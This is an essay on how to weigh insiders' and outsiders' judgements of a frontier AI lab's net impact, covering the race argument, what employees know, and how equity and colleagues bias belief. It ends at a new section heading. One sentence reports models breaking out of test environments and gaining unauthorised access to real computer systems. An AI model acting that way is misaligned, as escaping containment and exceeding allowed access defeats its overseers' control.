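# Insider Information and Insider Bias in Judging a Frontier AI Lab's Net Impact

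## Frontier labs, net impact and the people who judge it

A handful of companies train the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, and people disagree about whether the world is better off because those companies exist. Much of the best-informed opinion comes from the companies' own staff, who also earn their living there. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from one of them, Anthropic, and publicly warned that it and its rival OpenAI were "gambling with our lives", as MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) reported. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research into making AI systems do what their developers intend). According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing all humans within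 a decade above 10%. Both knew the company from the inside and agreed about the danger, but Hubinger stayed, and anyone listening has to decide how much weight to give each of them.

A frontier lab is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains the most capable AI models. The companies that qualify change over time. The careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, in its guide *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, revised August 2024), named OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic as the leaders at the time, with Mistral and xAI as contenders.

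An insider is a current employee of the lab in question, a leaver is a former employee who speaks about the lab after leaving, and everyone else is an outsider. These labels describe a person's relation to one particular lab, so an OpenAI engineer is an outsider to Anthropic. Coxon, who did research at both companies over three years, is a leaver from both. Some people are hard to classify. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, published a long assessment of Anthropic between leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. He was strictly still an outsider when he wrote it, but he already had a job at Anthropic lined up.

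### Net impact and two questions that resemble it

A lab's net impact is how much better or worse the world is than it would have been if the lab had never existed. Nobody can observe that other world, so anyone who estimates net impact has to imagine it in some detail, including where the lab's researchers would have worked, which companies would have received its investors' money, and who would now hold its place in the market.

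Carlsmith pictured the AI landscape with and without Anthropic, felt worse about the version without it, and concluded that the company was net positive "in expectation", though he was less sure of this than he would like. "In expectation" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability, so a lab can be net positive in this sense and still end in disaster. In the same essay, Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the technology Anthropic and its competitors are building destroys humanity's future, and he thought Anthropic had a serious chance of playing an important part in that.

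Discussions of a lab's net impact often slide into asking whether it is better than its rivals, which is a different question. A lab can be safer than its rivals and still make catastrophe more likely, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a careless lab is on course to build a powerful system, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. A careful lab then enters the market. It has an even chance of finishing first, and if it does, the chance of catastrophe is 15%. But the careless lab now hurries and skips some of its tests, which raises the chance of catastrophe to 30% if it wins. The overall chance is half of 15% plus half of 30%, or 22.5%, which is higher than if the careful lab had stayed out. If the careless lab doesn't rush and its risk stays at 20%, the overall chance falls to 17.5%, and the careful lab has done good. The careful lab behaves the same way in both cases, so whether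 it does good or harm here depends on how the careless lab reacts.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the AI industry closely, wrote in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that a company can "be the best given the alternatives, and insufficient to meet the moment." Someone who sees Anthropic that way can recommend it over every competitor and still expect the whole enterprise to go badly.

People also confuse a lab's net impact with the impact of one employee's job there. 80,000 Hours argued that staff in certain roles, such as safety research or protecting a model's files from theft, can reduce risk even if their employer is making the world more dangerous overall. Carlsmith similarly argued that whether Anthropic's net impact was good or bad did not settle his own choice, which depended on whether his working there would be net good. A person can also do harmful work at a lab whose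 net impact is good.

A lab's impact should be judged against a world without the company, and an employee's against the same company with someone else in the job or the job unfilled. 80,000 Hours found weak the argument that an individual's choice hardly matters because another applicant would do the same work. A job offer is some evidence that the person would do the work better than the next candidate, and so would do more damage if the work is harmful. High salaries and fast hiring also suggest that labs are short of talent. Because the two comparisons differ, an employee's explanation of why their own work is worthwhile may be sound and still be very little evidence about the lab's impact.

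### What goes into the sum

The benefit that labs themselves stress most is safety research. In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic argues that this research requires the largest models because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods behave differently as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of the danger could come only from working with large models. Other developers benefit from this research only to the extent that the lab shares it.

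A lab can also change the norms of its industry. 80,000 Hours gave the example of Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy", a set of rules tying further development to safety measures, which seems to have influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write comparable documents within about a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls the general idea a "race to the top", and *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes the aim as making AI companies compete on safety. A company with a leading model can also influence policy, because governments listen to it and it can support rules that bind its competitors as well as itself. A lab can raise public awareness by testing its own systems for danger and publishing what it finds, and it may be more believable than a critic who has never had access to those systems.

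The first harm is faster progress. Most jobs at a frontier lab, including sales and fundraising, help the company build more capable systems sooner. This leaves less time for safety work, which 80,000 Hours regarded as a powerful reason against joining one. A separate harm is pressure on rivals, because a lab can speed up the field without publishing anything, by releasing a good product that competitors feel they have to match. The lab's own systems can also cause accidents. According to MPR News, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced in the summer of 2026 that some of their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Finally, other people can misuse a lab's models, and Amodei names cyberattacks and bioterrorism as the main worries.

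Several of these items could count as either benefits or harms. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the model towards the answers people prefer. This training method makes models easier to control, but it also made them more useful, which arguably sped up the whole field. Policy influence is a benefit only if the lab asks for good policy. Some people also defend faster progress. They argue that a slowdown now might lead to a more dangerous jump later, because computing power would keep accumulating and developers could then use it all at once. They also argue that delay harms people whom AI could have helped. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and for anyone who shares that belief, each year of waiting means more preventable deaths.

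Information about a lab cannot settle how to weigh such benefits against a risk of extinction, because the answer depends partly on values. Carlsmith thought the medical and economic benefits, though serious, do not currently justify the risk of anyone developing superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He thought the only viable justification was that somebody else might develop it anyway.

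### The race argument

Most defences of a frontier lab rely partly on the race argument, which holds that if a careful lab stops or slows, a less careful one will lead instead. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its model to think and behave, calls the company's existence a "calculated bet". Anthropic reasons that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Amodei has also made a geopolitical version of the argument, that one result of not building AI is to place it in the hands of authoritarian powers.

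The argument depends on four claims, and a person can accept some of them and reject the rest.

One assumption behind the race argument is that powerful AI is coming regardless of what the lab does. Amodei holds that pausing AI development is infeasible and undesirable. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the AI Futures Project, answered that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race whatever happened, Lifland would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. Lifland therefore accepts a form of the race argument, and the disagreement is over whether anyone may rely on it before a serious attempt at coordination.

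The argument also assumes that the lab is more careful than whoever would replace it. 80,000 Hours pointed out that the case for helping one company move faster holds only for someone who thinks that company is particularly responsible. Every lab can make this argument about its competitors. When two labs each use it to justify moving faster, both speed up, even though at least one is wrong about which lab is more careful.

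Care also has to make a difference to the outcome. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected the picture of AI as a throw of dice with fixed odds. He wrote that whether developers lose control of a model depends on how carefully they train it, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. For Mowshowitz, the whole assessment depends on this claim. Anthropic looks great to someone who thinks the problems are hard but solvable with its methods, but if they are much harder than that, things look grim whichever lab is ahead.

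Finally, the good the lab does at the frontier has to exceed the harm it does by being there. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in 2023, when it described a trade-off between research that might speed up dangerous technology and caution that would leave the most safety-minded researchers working on outdated systems.

Even if all four claims hold, the race argument does not fully answer the question about net impact, because it concerns what would happen if the lab stopped now, while net impact covers everything since the lab's founding. A company might have done harm by helping to start a race and do further harm by dropping out, if its rivals would continue at the same speed with one fewer careful competitor. Carlsmith made a similar distinction. He thought a wiser and better coordinated world would not allow any company, including Anthropic, to pursue superintelligence with present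 knowledge, but that this did not mean Anthropic should shut down unilaterally in the actual world.

### Internal and external questions

Judging a lab's net impact involves both internal and external questions. Internal questions are about safety practice, culture and the conduct of leaders, such as whether the lab follows its own safety policy when a release date is close, whether a junior researcher can object to a decision without damaging their career, and whether leaders tell the public what they tell each other. External questions are about the lab's effects on the rest of the world, such as whether it led rivals to release models sooner, whether it led governments to pass better or worse laws, and how much later a given capability would have arrived without it.

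The race argument depends on an external question, whether rivals would fill the gap, and an internal one, whether this lab is more careful than those rivals. Answering the internal question takes inside knowledge of several companies, and most insiders have seen only one of them lately. Judging net impact therefore requires knowledge that no single job provides. An employee may know exactly how a safety test went but have no better idea than a newspaper reader of what a foreign competitor would have done.

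On the internal questions, though, the people who know most also have the most at stake in the answer. Axios' journalists argued in September 2026 that ignoring lab staff's warnings would be reckless because staff see models the public has not seen. They also reported critics' charge that Anthropic and OpenAI exaggerate how powerful their products are in order to raise their valuations and invite regulation that would favour them. 80,000 Hours warned that some employees find the money too good to leave when they think they should, and that colleagues can shift a person's views for reasons the person would not endorse on reflection. Anthropic's 2023 account of its beliefs about rapid AI progress admitted that "perhaps we're biased by our work on AI development."

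Outsiders usually have less money at stake in how a lab's net impact is judged, although a competitor, an investor or a critic with a public reputation may have a lot. Outsiders also have less information about the lab. Someone who ignored everyone with shares in a lab or friends who work there would lose nearly all the first-hand testimony about what happens inside it.

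## What employees know and which questions it answers

The value of an insider's testimony depends on how much insiders know that outsiders don't. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, tried to estimate this in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (2026). He compared taking a job at a frontier lab, where he would see the private information its employees normally see, with staying outside and getting a crystal ball that showed him everything he would otherwise learn over the next few months. He asked how many months ahead the crystal ball would have to show him for the two options to help him equally in making AI go well, and guessed 2.5.

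Shlegeris said he was not very sure of the figure. It is similar to the median view of the lab staff he asked, but his survey was informal and he would like somebody to run a proper one. The figure also applies to Shlegeris himself, who is unusually well connected for an outsider. He talks to researchers at frontier labs all the time, follows the rumours, and occasionally hears what sound like leaks of important secrets, so a job at a lab would probably teach him less than it would teach someone who relies on news reports. The estimate also covers only information, and a reader who replied to Shlegeris argued that employees gain more from running their own experiments than they would from reading all of the lab's internal results.

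### Three kinds of inside information

Shlegeris thought employees' most important advantage was their knowledge of safety work and corporate attitudes. Staff know much more than outsiders about how their lab trains its current models to behave well, what tends to go wrong, and what the lab does about it. One example is character training, in which developers shape a model's personality and values. Shlegeris thought the public knew very little about how labs do this, though another reader considered labs fairly open about it. Staff can also see how colleagues react to evidence that a model is misaligned, and who is likely to decide well under pressure. This isn't exactly secret, but outsiders find it hard to assess, and it may vary between companies.

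Knowledge of what unreleased models can do came second. OpenAI finished GPT-4's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, about seven months before releasing it. It also kept o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, secret for about ten months. By May 2026, when Shlegeris was writing, competition had mostly closed this gap, because labs now tend to release models soon after they finish training and testing them. Even when Anthropic held back a model called Mythos, it published test results a month after starting to use it internally.

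Shlegeris ranked algorithms and model designs last. One exception was the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how best to divide a fixed amount of computing power between a bigger model and more training data. People at Anthropic and OpenAI knew about these laws before DeepMind published them, and knowing them would have helped outsiders predict AI progress. But he doubted that labs have many secrets of this kind. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, are not far behind the labs' own, and most of what researchers know about misalignment doesn't depend on such details.

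A reader had the opposite impression, that labs have kept many trade secrets from the public, but could not reconcile it with the strength of open-weight models. One possible explanation was distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's output and so gets some of the benefit of a secret without learning it. The same reader said that people inside a lab work on an idea for years before the lab knows whether it will succeed. An employee who hears about such ideas may see much further ahead than 2.5 months, but will also hear about many that fail.

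Shlegeris expected the gap to shrink in the near term, because competition pushes labs to release models faster, and then to widen. One company might pull ahead because its AI systems were speeding up its own research. With less to fear from competitors, it could keep its best models to itself, and the products outsiders saw would fall further behind those models. Labs are also moving towards selling finished applications, which reveal less about the model underneath.

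In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) found that many researchers expect this kind of secrecy. They interviewed 25 people from labs, universities and elsewhere in August and September 2025, and 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the strongest coding and research systems for internal use. The most common reasons were to keep an advantage over competitors and to save scarce computing power for the lab's own research. But some interviewees thought labs would have to release their best models because they need revenue to satisfy investors.

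Two months of foresight would also be more valuable if progress sped up. The evaluation nonprofit METR believes, based on internal data, that this has already happened at Anthropic. Regulation could make the foresight less valuable. Shlegeris mentioned SB-53, a California law that requires companies to report to a state agency every three months on the risks from models they use internally.

### What employees cannot see

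Labs restrict the flow of information between teams. Shlegeris guessed that being a technical employee closes more than half of the knowledge gap between an outsider like him and the company's chief executive. An ordinary researcher still misses a good deal, which may include the plans and negotiations that determine how the lab will behave.

Employees also have to wait for news of other labs' secrets, although some labs are good at tracking rumours about their competitors. Shlegeris had heard that while OpenAI was being secretive about its method for training models to reason step by step, the company wrongly assumed that its competitors already knew the method. If so, people with full access to one of the field's most important secrets didn't realise it was still a secret. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was much better than most people, including employees of American labs, seem to have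 expected. ChatGPT's success surprised even the people who had worked on it.

Much of what employees know about their leaders comes from what the leaders tell them. One frontier-lab researcher told Field and colleagues that leaders there were aware of the worries about AI automating its own development, brought them up unprompted, and encouraged staff to think about them. This is good evidence that staff can discuss the subject freely, but weaker evidence of what the leaders would do if a safety measure threatened their lead. Leaders who had already decided to go ahead regardless might say the same things to keep worried staff from leaving. An employee who attends the decisive meetings can compare what leaders say with what they do, but one who learns of decisions from a company-wide message can't, and may repeat a misleading account in good faith.

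Access to secrets can even make people worse at learning from those who lack it. Another reply to Shlegeris pointed out that staff who are sure their own lab has the secret to some capability may disregard outside research on it. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, similarly warned Henry Kissinger that officials with access to secret intelligence soon stop listening to people without it, and take two or three years to notice how much the intelligence leaves out or gets wrong.

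### Whether employees make better predictions

If inside knowledge is valuable, employees should be less surprised than other people by what happens next. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, has claimed that median lab staff often underpredict both AI capabilities progress and alarming alignment failures, because working at a lab distorts how safety researchers think. Gao gave no figures for either. Someone replied that many people outside labs underpredict capabilities too, which is a fair point but doesn't address the claim about alignment failures.

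A proper test of the claim would collect dated forecasts from lab staff and well-informed outsiders and score both against events. Several projects have done part of this. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) surveyed 339 experts about AI's future, including technical staff at frontier labs, and found no systematic differences between the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists. If private information gave industry staff a very different picture of where AI was heading, the survey should have shown some sign of it, although the effect could be hard to see if only some of the industry group worked at frontier labs.

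The heads of frontier labs, however, predicted human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029, while the median panellist expected much slower progress. They may know more than their employees, or have more to gain from bold predictions, and this kind of survey can't show which explanation is right.

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) also found that differences between groups were small compared with the disagreements within them. The researchers had only 27 people from AI companies in their sample and did not treat them as representative of the industry.

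The interviews by Field and colleagues showed a clearer divide. Most of the seven current lab employees saw a clear path to automating AI research, while academics' views were more spread out and several saw major obstacles. A former lab researcher attributed the difference to first-hand experience, since people inside labs had watched earlier objections turn out to be false. Other interviewees said that researchers who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join a lab. If experience alone explained the divide, people who had left the labs should mostly agree with those who stayed, at least about what they saw while they were there. The four former employees interviewed had mixed views, but four people are too few to show much, and only 25 of the 182 researchers invited took part.

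All of this concerns what people expect, which may differ from what happens. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), even experts with direct technical knowledge have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most kinds of work), so it is hard to know how far to trust their probabilities. Some shorter-term forecasts have been scored. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers forecasts that 169 people made in 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. On the 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, subject experts did about as well as "superforecasters", people with a proven record of accurate prediction. Subject expertise evidently gave the experts no lead over skilled forecasters, though these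 experts were not a sample of lab staff.

Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* shows how well people can predict AI progress without a lab's private information. The 421 forecasters came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and most were fairly junior. The table compares their median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

| Forecast | Median forecast | Result |
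|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (1 is the human experts' baseline) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, real software problems | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, professional cybersecurity competition tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
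| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasters were almost exactly right on two of the five technical tests. They predicted only about half of the labs' actual revenue, a figure some employees can look up. Their Cybench forecast was wrong partly because they overestimated how reluctant labs would be to report high hacking scores, which an employee might have judged better. But working at a lab would hardly have helped anyone predict how worried the American public would be.

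A later survey suggests that lab staff are not alone in underpredicting capabilities, as the reply to Gao said. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) includes forecasts of the longest software task that an AI model would complete with an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Mythos on 8 May, before the survey had closed and with more than seven months of the year left.

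### Who can judge each part of net impact

Employees have their clearest advantage in judging how leaders react to bad news. If a safety test gives an alarming result a week before a launch, the people involved can see whether managers delay the launch, order more tests or ask for a gentler write-up. Outsiders may see only the published report. Staff are also likely to hear first about accidents and near misses, including any that the lab never discloses. The lab can also see how people try to abuse its models, but the victims and the police may know more about the damage.

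The value of a lab's safety research depends partly on whether the lab applies it to its own models, which staff can check. Staff also know about failed projects that nobody wrote up. Once the lab has published a method, researchers elsewhere can judge whether it works and whether somebody else would soon have found it. They may judge the second question better than staff can, if Gao is right that people at labs underrate outside work.

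The race argument also requires that care makes a difference to the outcome, which depends on how hard it is to align powerful AI. Insiders may have less of an advantage on this question than one would expect. Some employees told Shlegeris that inside information about training and alignment problems had moderately changed their view of the risk, but others said it had not changed it much.

Employees of an AI lab know how much a discovery improved their own models, but it is harder for them to judge how much it sped up progress across the field. They would also need to know what competitors had already found and kept secret, and how soon competitors would have found the rest.

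The people who know most about a lab's influence on its rivals work for those rivals. The people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind who wrote safety policies after Anthropic published its own in 2023 know better than anyone at Anthropic what prompted those policies. Similarly, a rival's managers are the ones who know whether they moved up a launch because of another company's product.

Employees of American labs have little advantage over outsiders in judging Chinese AI development, as their surprise at DeepSeek-V3 illustrates. People who know Chinese AI companies and the Chinese government are better placed to judge whether Chinese developers would keep racing if an American lab paused. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies were interested mainly in applications and making money. This is one person's impression from 2025 and doesn't settle the matter, but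 most engineers in San Francisco would learn nothing at work that could improve on it.

When a lab tries to influence regulation, its lobbyists know what they asked for in private and legislators know what changed their minds, but a researcher at the lab may know neither. Anyone can study the resulting laws, and anyone who can pay for a survey can measure whether the lab's warnings have changed public opinion.

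Staff may know early what the next model can do, but they can infer little from this about its effects on society. Karger and colleagues broke down the variation in economists' forecasts of American economic growth in 2030 by source. Disagreement about how fast AI would advance accounted for 0.3% of it, and disagreement about how a given level of AI would affect growth accounted for 16.1%. Nearly all the rest came from individual economists' own uncertainty. The split is approximate, because two economists could read the same description of future AI and imagine somewhat different systems. Even so, knowing exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would have left most of the economists' disagreement in place.

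### How much uncertainty inside knowledge removes

A similar calculation, with invented numbers, shows how much inside knowledge could help someone judge a lab's net impact. Suppose a person scores the lab by adding an internal part, for how carefully people run it, and an external part, for its effects on rivals, governments and the pace of progress. The person is unsure about both, with a standard deviation of 1 for the internal part and 3 for the external part. Standard deviation measures how widely the plausible values spread around their average, and variance is its square. Suppose also that the two parts are independent, so learning about one gives no information about the other.

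The variances of independent quantities add, so the total variance is 1² + 3² = 10. Someone who learned everything about the internal part would remove 10% of it, and the standard deviation of the overall score would fall only from about 3.2 to 3. A real employee, who sees part of one lab, would remove less. If the employee removed half of the internal variance, the total variance would fall by 5%.

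If the internal part instead has a standard deviation of 3 and the external part 1, perfect internal knowledge removes 90% of the variance and lowers the overall standard deviation from about 3.2 to 1.

The two parts may not be independent. A lab whose leaders cut corners on testing may also release products early and push its rivals to hurry, so evidence of carelessness inside the lab would also be evidence of harm outside it. Suppose the two parts have a linear relationship with a correlation of 0.5. With the original figures, the total variance rises to 13, and perfect knowledge of the internal part reduces it to 6.75. Inside knowledge then removes 48% of the variance instead of 10%, even though the external part is still more uncertain. An employee's knowledge can therefore help in judging a lab's outside effects, even if the employee has observed none of them, as long as the lab's internal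 conduct is really linked to those effects.

Which figures are closer to the truth depends on what a person is still unsure about. Someone who already believes that rivals would fill any gap the lab left, and doubts only whether the lab keeps its safety promises, is mostly unsure about what happens inside the lab and can learn a great deal from a well-placed employee. Someone who is satisfied that the lab is careful, but doesn't know whether founding it made the race faster, might learn very little from years of working there.

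## How stakes and contracts affect what employees believe and say

Before employees tell the public about something they saw at work, they decide what it means and how much of that conclusion to share. Money, pride and friendship mostly affect the first decision. They can lead to motivated reasoning, in which people sincerely reach the conclusion they have reason to want because they search for and weigh evidence unevenly. Contracts and the fear of dismissal mostly affect the second decision. A listener can sometimes get around a contract by talking to an employee in private, but this won't correct the employee's sincere mistakes.

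### What employees stand to lose

Anthropic's employees have the best-documented stakes, because the company had to publish their holdings before it listed its shares on 19 November 2026. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion options and more than 1.1 billion units of other equity. Each option gave its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price. That price averaged $2.91, so at the offer price of $83 an option was worth about $80 on average. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee* (Fore, 2026) values the options and other equity together at $232 billion, or roughly $44 million for each of the company's 5,300 employees.

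Early staff hold far more than recent ones. Cameron cites an estimate that 600 early employees have over $100 million each and up to 2,800 have over $10 million, which leaves nearly half the staff below $10 million. Much of this wealth will stay tied to the share price for a while. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day, and can sell another 35% after the company reports its 2026 earnings. Someone with the average $44 million who sold 10% at the offer price would still have had $39.6 million in shares. If Anthropic then delayed a model for safety reasons and the price fell by 10%, that person would lose about $4 million.

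Promising the money to charity only partly removes this incentive. Fore reported that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, so they have less to gain personally. But a donor also wants the shares to rise, and may be less suspicious of that wish than someone who plans to keep the money. Carlsmith said he would accept Anthropic equity partly so that he could donate, and partly for his own security, his family and his freedom to choose later work. He acknowledged the conflict of interest and said he might give up the shares if his role or the situation changed.

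Employees elsewhere have stakes too. One OpenAI researcher's equity was worth nearly $2 million in 2024. Google DeepMind pays its staff partly in shares of its parent company, Alphabet. The share price also depends on advertising and other things, so a single decision about an AI model probably affects DeepMind employees' wealth less. Employees can also lose money by leaving. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon gave up equity when he resigned from Anthropic.

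Money may not be the strongest influence. When readers questioned Carlsmith's decision, an Anthropic employee with equity replied that the equity accounted for a tiny fraction of the pressure on their judgement. The employee thought colleagues, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge had more effect. Another reader answered that people are not aware of everything that sways them, so not noticing money's influence is poor evidence that it has none. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to trust the self-assessment.

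Ivan Vendrov's memoir *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) shows how colleagues can affect a person's beliefs without any dishonesty. Vendrov, who had a junior job at Anthropic from October 2022 to May 2023, recalls doubting within weeks that the company's alignment methods would work on much more capable systems. He suppressed his doubts because his colleagues were brilliant, the leaders responded well to criticism, and he knew he was too fond of his own grand theories. By December he was unhappy and felt the company was not doing what mattered, but he could not win any of the arguments and decided he needed to work harder and find better ones.

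It was reasonable to defer for these reasons, and a sensible newcomer whose doubts were mistaken would have done the same. So it is hard to tell, even afterwards, whether Vendrov was learning from people who knew more or adjusting to a group. He wrote from memory and warned that his account over-represented emotionally intense moments.

### Zarkesh's letter to his former colleagues

A week after Anthropic's listing, another former employee published a more systematic account of how people there come to believe in the company. Shaya Zarkesh joined in October 2024 to train models to operate computers, and later led a team that built internal research infrastructure. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he wrote that he had quit about three months earlier, partly because he was no longer confident that Anthropic's existence made the world better off. After leaving, he had hundreds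 of conversations with journalists, people in AI safety and employees of other labs, which strengthened some of his reservations.

Zarkesh believes that the founders of Anthropic, his former employer, were sincere, that the company selects altruistic staff, and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But he argues that well-intentioned people who think Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. That makes it easier to justify compromising on safety when caution might make the company lose its position. He gradually became disturbed by how much it seemed to take for Anthropic to make any decision that risked falling behind.

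He thinks this explains how the company's strategy changed. At first, Anthropic was unsure whether it should do research on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually it came to see pushing towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, as desirable. Zarkesh also attributes two policy changes to competition. Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause its own progress under certain conditions even if nobody else paused. It also decided to end zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of what certain business customers send to its models, and then reversed that decision.

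Some of this drift could be honest learning. A company may reasonably drop a promise to pause alone if it learns that its rivals would carry on. The changes Zarkesh lists all made it easier for Anthropic to compete, as one would expect from motivated reasoning, but he chose them to illustrate his argument. He also credits Anthropic with decisions that went the other way, such as bringing in external evaluators, delaying its next major training run and moving a substantial number of researchers from capabilities work to safety. He praises its alignment research, its work with politicians, the precedents it set for transparency and its efforts to make people aware of AI's risks.

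Even so, Zarkesh finds it hard to justify Anthropic's net impact. He believes the company significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier and by pressuring OpenAI and Google to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. He argues that Chinese developers also gained by distilling its models. He is more concerned that Anthropic's hawkish views of its competitors and of China have made national and international cooperation harder.

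Zarkesh connects these harms to incentives. Much of Anthropic's case for pushing the frontier is that it doesn't trust anyone else to lead. If its staff came to think better of OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, they would find their own speed harder to defend, so the company has a reason to keep thinking badly of its competitors. He sees the same incentive in individuals. People who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful, and Zarkesh found that possibility harder to dismiss as Anthropic's rivals came to share its worries.

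This argument explains why Anthropic's staff might keep distrusting their rivals even if the rivals became trustworthy, but it doesn't show that the rivals are trustworthy. A lab surrounded by reckless competitors would have the same incentive to distrust them, and its distrust would be justified. Any other lab that relies on the race argument also has this incentive.

A better test is how people respond when a rival gives something up in order to cooperate. Zarkesh's example is OpenAI publishing its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. Labs normally guard these figures closely, and OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Zarkesh considers the disclosure a conciliatory gesture that could help labs agree on how to slow down together. He concedes that OpenAI may expect to benefit from a limit based on this measure, and that the measure is only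 a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. Someone at Anthropic could therefore reject such a limit for good reasons or self-serving ones, and Zarkesh thinks the company itself may struggle to tell which.

His position affects how much weight each part of the letter deserves. He led a team at Anthropic, so he can say a good deal about which compromises colleagues were willing to make. His job gave him less of an advantage on external questions, such as whether Anthropic sped up Chinese developers or changed OpenAI's plans. His conversations with rivals' employees help fill that gap, but those employees also have an interest in appearing trustworthy.

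Zarkesh reports that, even while he was questioning Anthropic's impact, he did not fully see the extent of his motivated reasoning until he left. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has also acknowledged motivated reasoning about his own work. If Zarkesh's experience is common, current employees who look for bias in themselves and find none have learned little. But someone who has quit over a doubt has a reason to want it to be justified, and Zarkesh had spent three months talking mostly to people outside the company. He may have changed his mind because he escaped one bias, because he acquired another, or both.

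### Why a stake doesn't make a belief false

The fact that lab employees are paid to believe their lab does good doesn't show that the belief is false. For example, Anthropic's staff have a stake in believing that their company is at least as careful as OpenAI, and OpenAI's staff have a stake in believing that theirs is at least as careful as Anthropic. At least one of those beliefs must be true.

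A stake in a lab makes an employee's opinion of it less informative. If an employee would have approved of the lab whatever happened there, their approval is not evidence of what happened. A listener who learns this should return to whatever they thought before hearing the opinion. To count the approval against the lab, the listener would have to assume that employees are more likely to approve of bad labs than good ones, which is rarely plausible.

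The stake also matters less when an employee offers an argument that other people can check. A listener who hears "Our leaders would stop if they had to" has to rely on the speaker's judgement. The listener needs much less trust if the employee argues that rivals would fill the gap and cites the dates when they released comparable models. The employee may still have picked favourable examples, but the listener can look for counterexamples.

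A belief can also lead to a stake. People who already think well of a lab are more likely to apply for a job there, and those who join receive shares. Knowing when someone formed a belief helps to tell the two cases apart, because a stake cannot have caused a belief that came before it.

Some people worried about AI long before anyone could make money from it. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Amodei and Chris Olah helped write *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* in 2016, about five years before they helped found Anthropic. They were well-paid researchers at Google at the time, but their pay did not depend on persuading people that AI was dangerous. Carlsmith published his main views on AI risk before he joined a lab, and said he was glad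 he had. These histories are evidence against the theory that lab staff invented the danger to advertise their products.

Worries about AI that predate a person's financial stake are much weaker evidence that any particular lab does good. Nobody could have had an opinion about Anthropic's net impact before Anthropic existed, and its founders acquired their shares at about the same time they formed that opinion. The charge of bias may therefore apply fully to a person's confidence in their employer even when it has little force against their worry about AI.

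A stake acquired later can also preserve an earlier belief. Suppose a researcher with no shares in any lab concluded in 2021, for good reasons, that a careful company at the frontier would make AI safer. By 2026 she has seen evidence on both sides and owns $10 million of that company's stock. The stock may be why she scrutinizes evidence against her belief more closely than evidence for it. So besides knowing when she formed the belief, one would want to know whether she would have given it up by now if she had never owned the shares.

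An employee's belief may even change without her noticing. If Zarkesh's account is right, an Anthropic employee could have said for years that a careful lab belongs at the frontier, while what that meant in practice shifted from staying close behind the leaders to pushing ahead. She would then have held only the first version of the belief from the start.

### Confidentiality and approval

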